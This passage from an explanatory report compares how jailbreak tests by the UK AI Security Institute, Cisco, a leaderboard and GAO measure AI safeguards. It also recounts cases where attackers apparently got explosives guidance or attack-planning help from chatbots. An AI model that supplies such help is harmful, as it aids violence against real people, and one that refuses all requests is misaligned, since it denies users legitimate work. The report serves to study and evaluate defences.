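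Developers' threat reports describe a broader and often more ordinary range of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes case studies of romance scams, other fraud and covert influence operations. OpenAI notes that the people behind such operations typically combine AI with other tools. Much of this work requires no jailbreak. A fraudster can use a model to write a friendly message or translate a social media post without asking for anything its developer trained it to refuse. The harm becomes visible only in how someone uses the text, so reviewing accounts is more promising here than making refusals stricter.

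These reports also include failed attempts. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles. Such cases show that people who misuse a model do not always get what they want.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that investigators found the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and avoiding the police. It also describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. In Canada, the family of a child wounded in a February 2026 shooting has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role.

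The chatbots' contribution in these cases is hard to judge because the attackers might have found the same information elsewhere. But the plan in the Finnish case developed over months, which shows why observation scope matters outside the laboratory.

Other attackers avoid the safeguards altogether. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre, who briefed members of Congress in April 2026, found that extremists were increasingly turning to models without built-in safeguards, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Patches to ChatGPT or Claude do not affect these users. The UK AI Security Institute expects this problem to grow, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the best models can still delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous abilities, giving society time to prepare.

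These records are not a representative sample. Threat reports cover only misuse that a company noticed on its own service and chose to publish, and researchers have obtained prompt logs from only some attackers. Skilled attackers who go unnoticed appear in neither, so the Talos logs are not evidence that elaborate jailbreak chains are rare among the most capable attackers.

### Why the results seem to conflict

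The tests asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Test | Harm | Safeguards | Attacker | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly biological misuse in its timed comparison | Complete systems | Experts working for hours | A method that works across many harmful requests |
| Cisco | Broad, including hate speech and specialised advice | The model alone | Single prompts, then an adapting attacker | One successful attack |
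| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber | The models' safeguards | An automated toolkit | A method that works on over 75% of a domain's requests |
| GAO | A bombing or an attack on the grid | Public products, including account suspension | Investigators using common techniques | One plan that experts considered workable |

Accurate results for the same jailbreak can seem to conflict just because they use different thresholds for success. If a jailbreak works on 30% of the harmful requests in a domain, a test that counts individual successes would give a 30% attack success rate, while FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreak. An investigator who needed only one plan and tried five different requests with the same method would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, if the tries were independent.

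Effort explains much of the difference between the institute's findings and FAR.AI's. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the seven hours required for the institute's harder test would cost $1,400. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would probably spend at least $14,000 on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times as much. The two figures are for different systems, so they aren't directly comparable, but they do show that a specialist's attack can be much cheaper even when an automated search is expensive.

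The domain probably matters most for the GAO tests, which covered conventional bombs, drones and firearms instead of the subjects with the strictest filters. Claude and ChatGPT could therefore give GAO's investigators a plan even if their safeguards against biological weapons were not weak. Timing also matters, because GAO ran its tests in the spring, before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and so tested an older Claude model.

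Cisco's results are also difficult to compare with others because a filter around the model might have stopped some of the attacks that Cisco counted as successes. Its rates therefore probably overstate how often the finished products would fail on those prompts. They may be closer to the risk for a company that builds its own app on a model without adding filters.

The testers also judged replies in different ways. GAO asked specialists whether a plan would work, while the institute's timed comparison measured whether the model complied, which doesn't show that a novice could use the answer. A single group could settle more of the disagreement by testing the same products on several kinds of harm, using both an automated toolkit and human experts, and having the same specialists judge all the replies. It would also need to send the products harmless requests, since a chatbot that refuses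 everything would pass all four of these tests.
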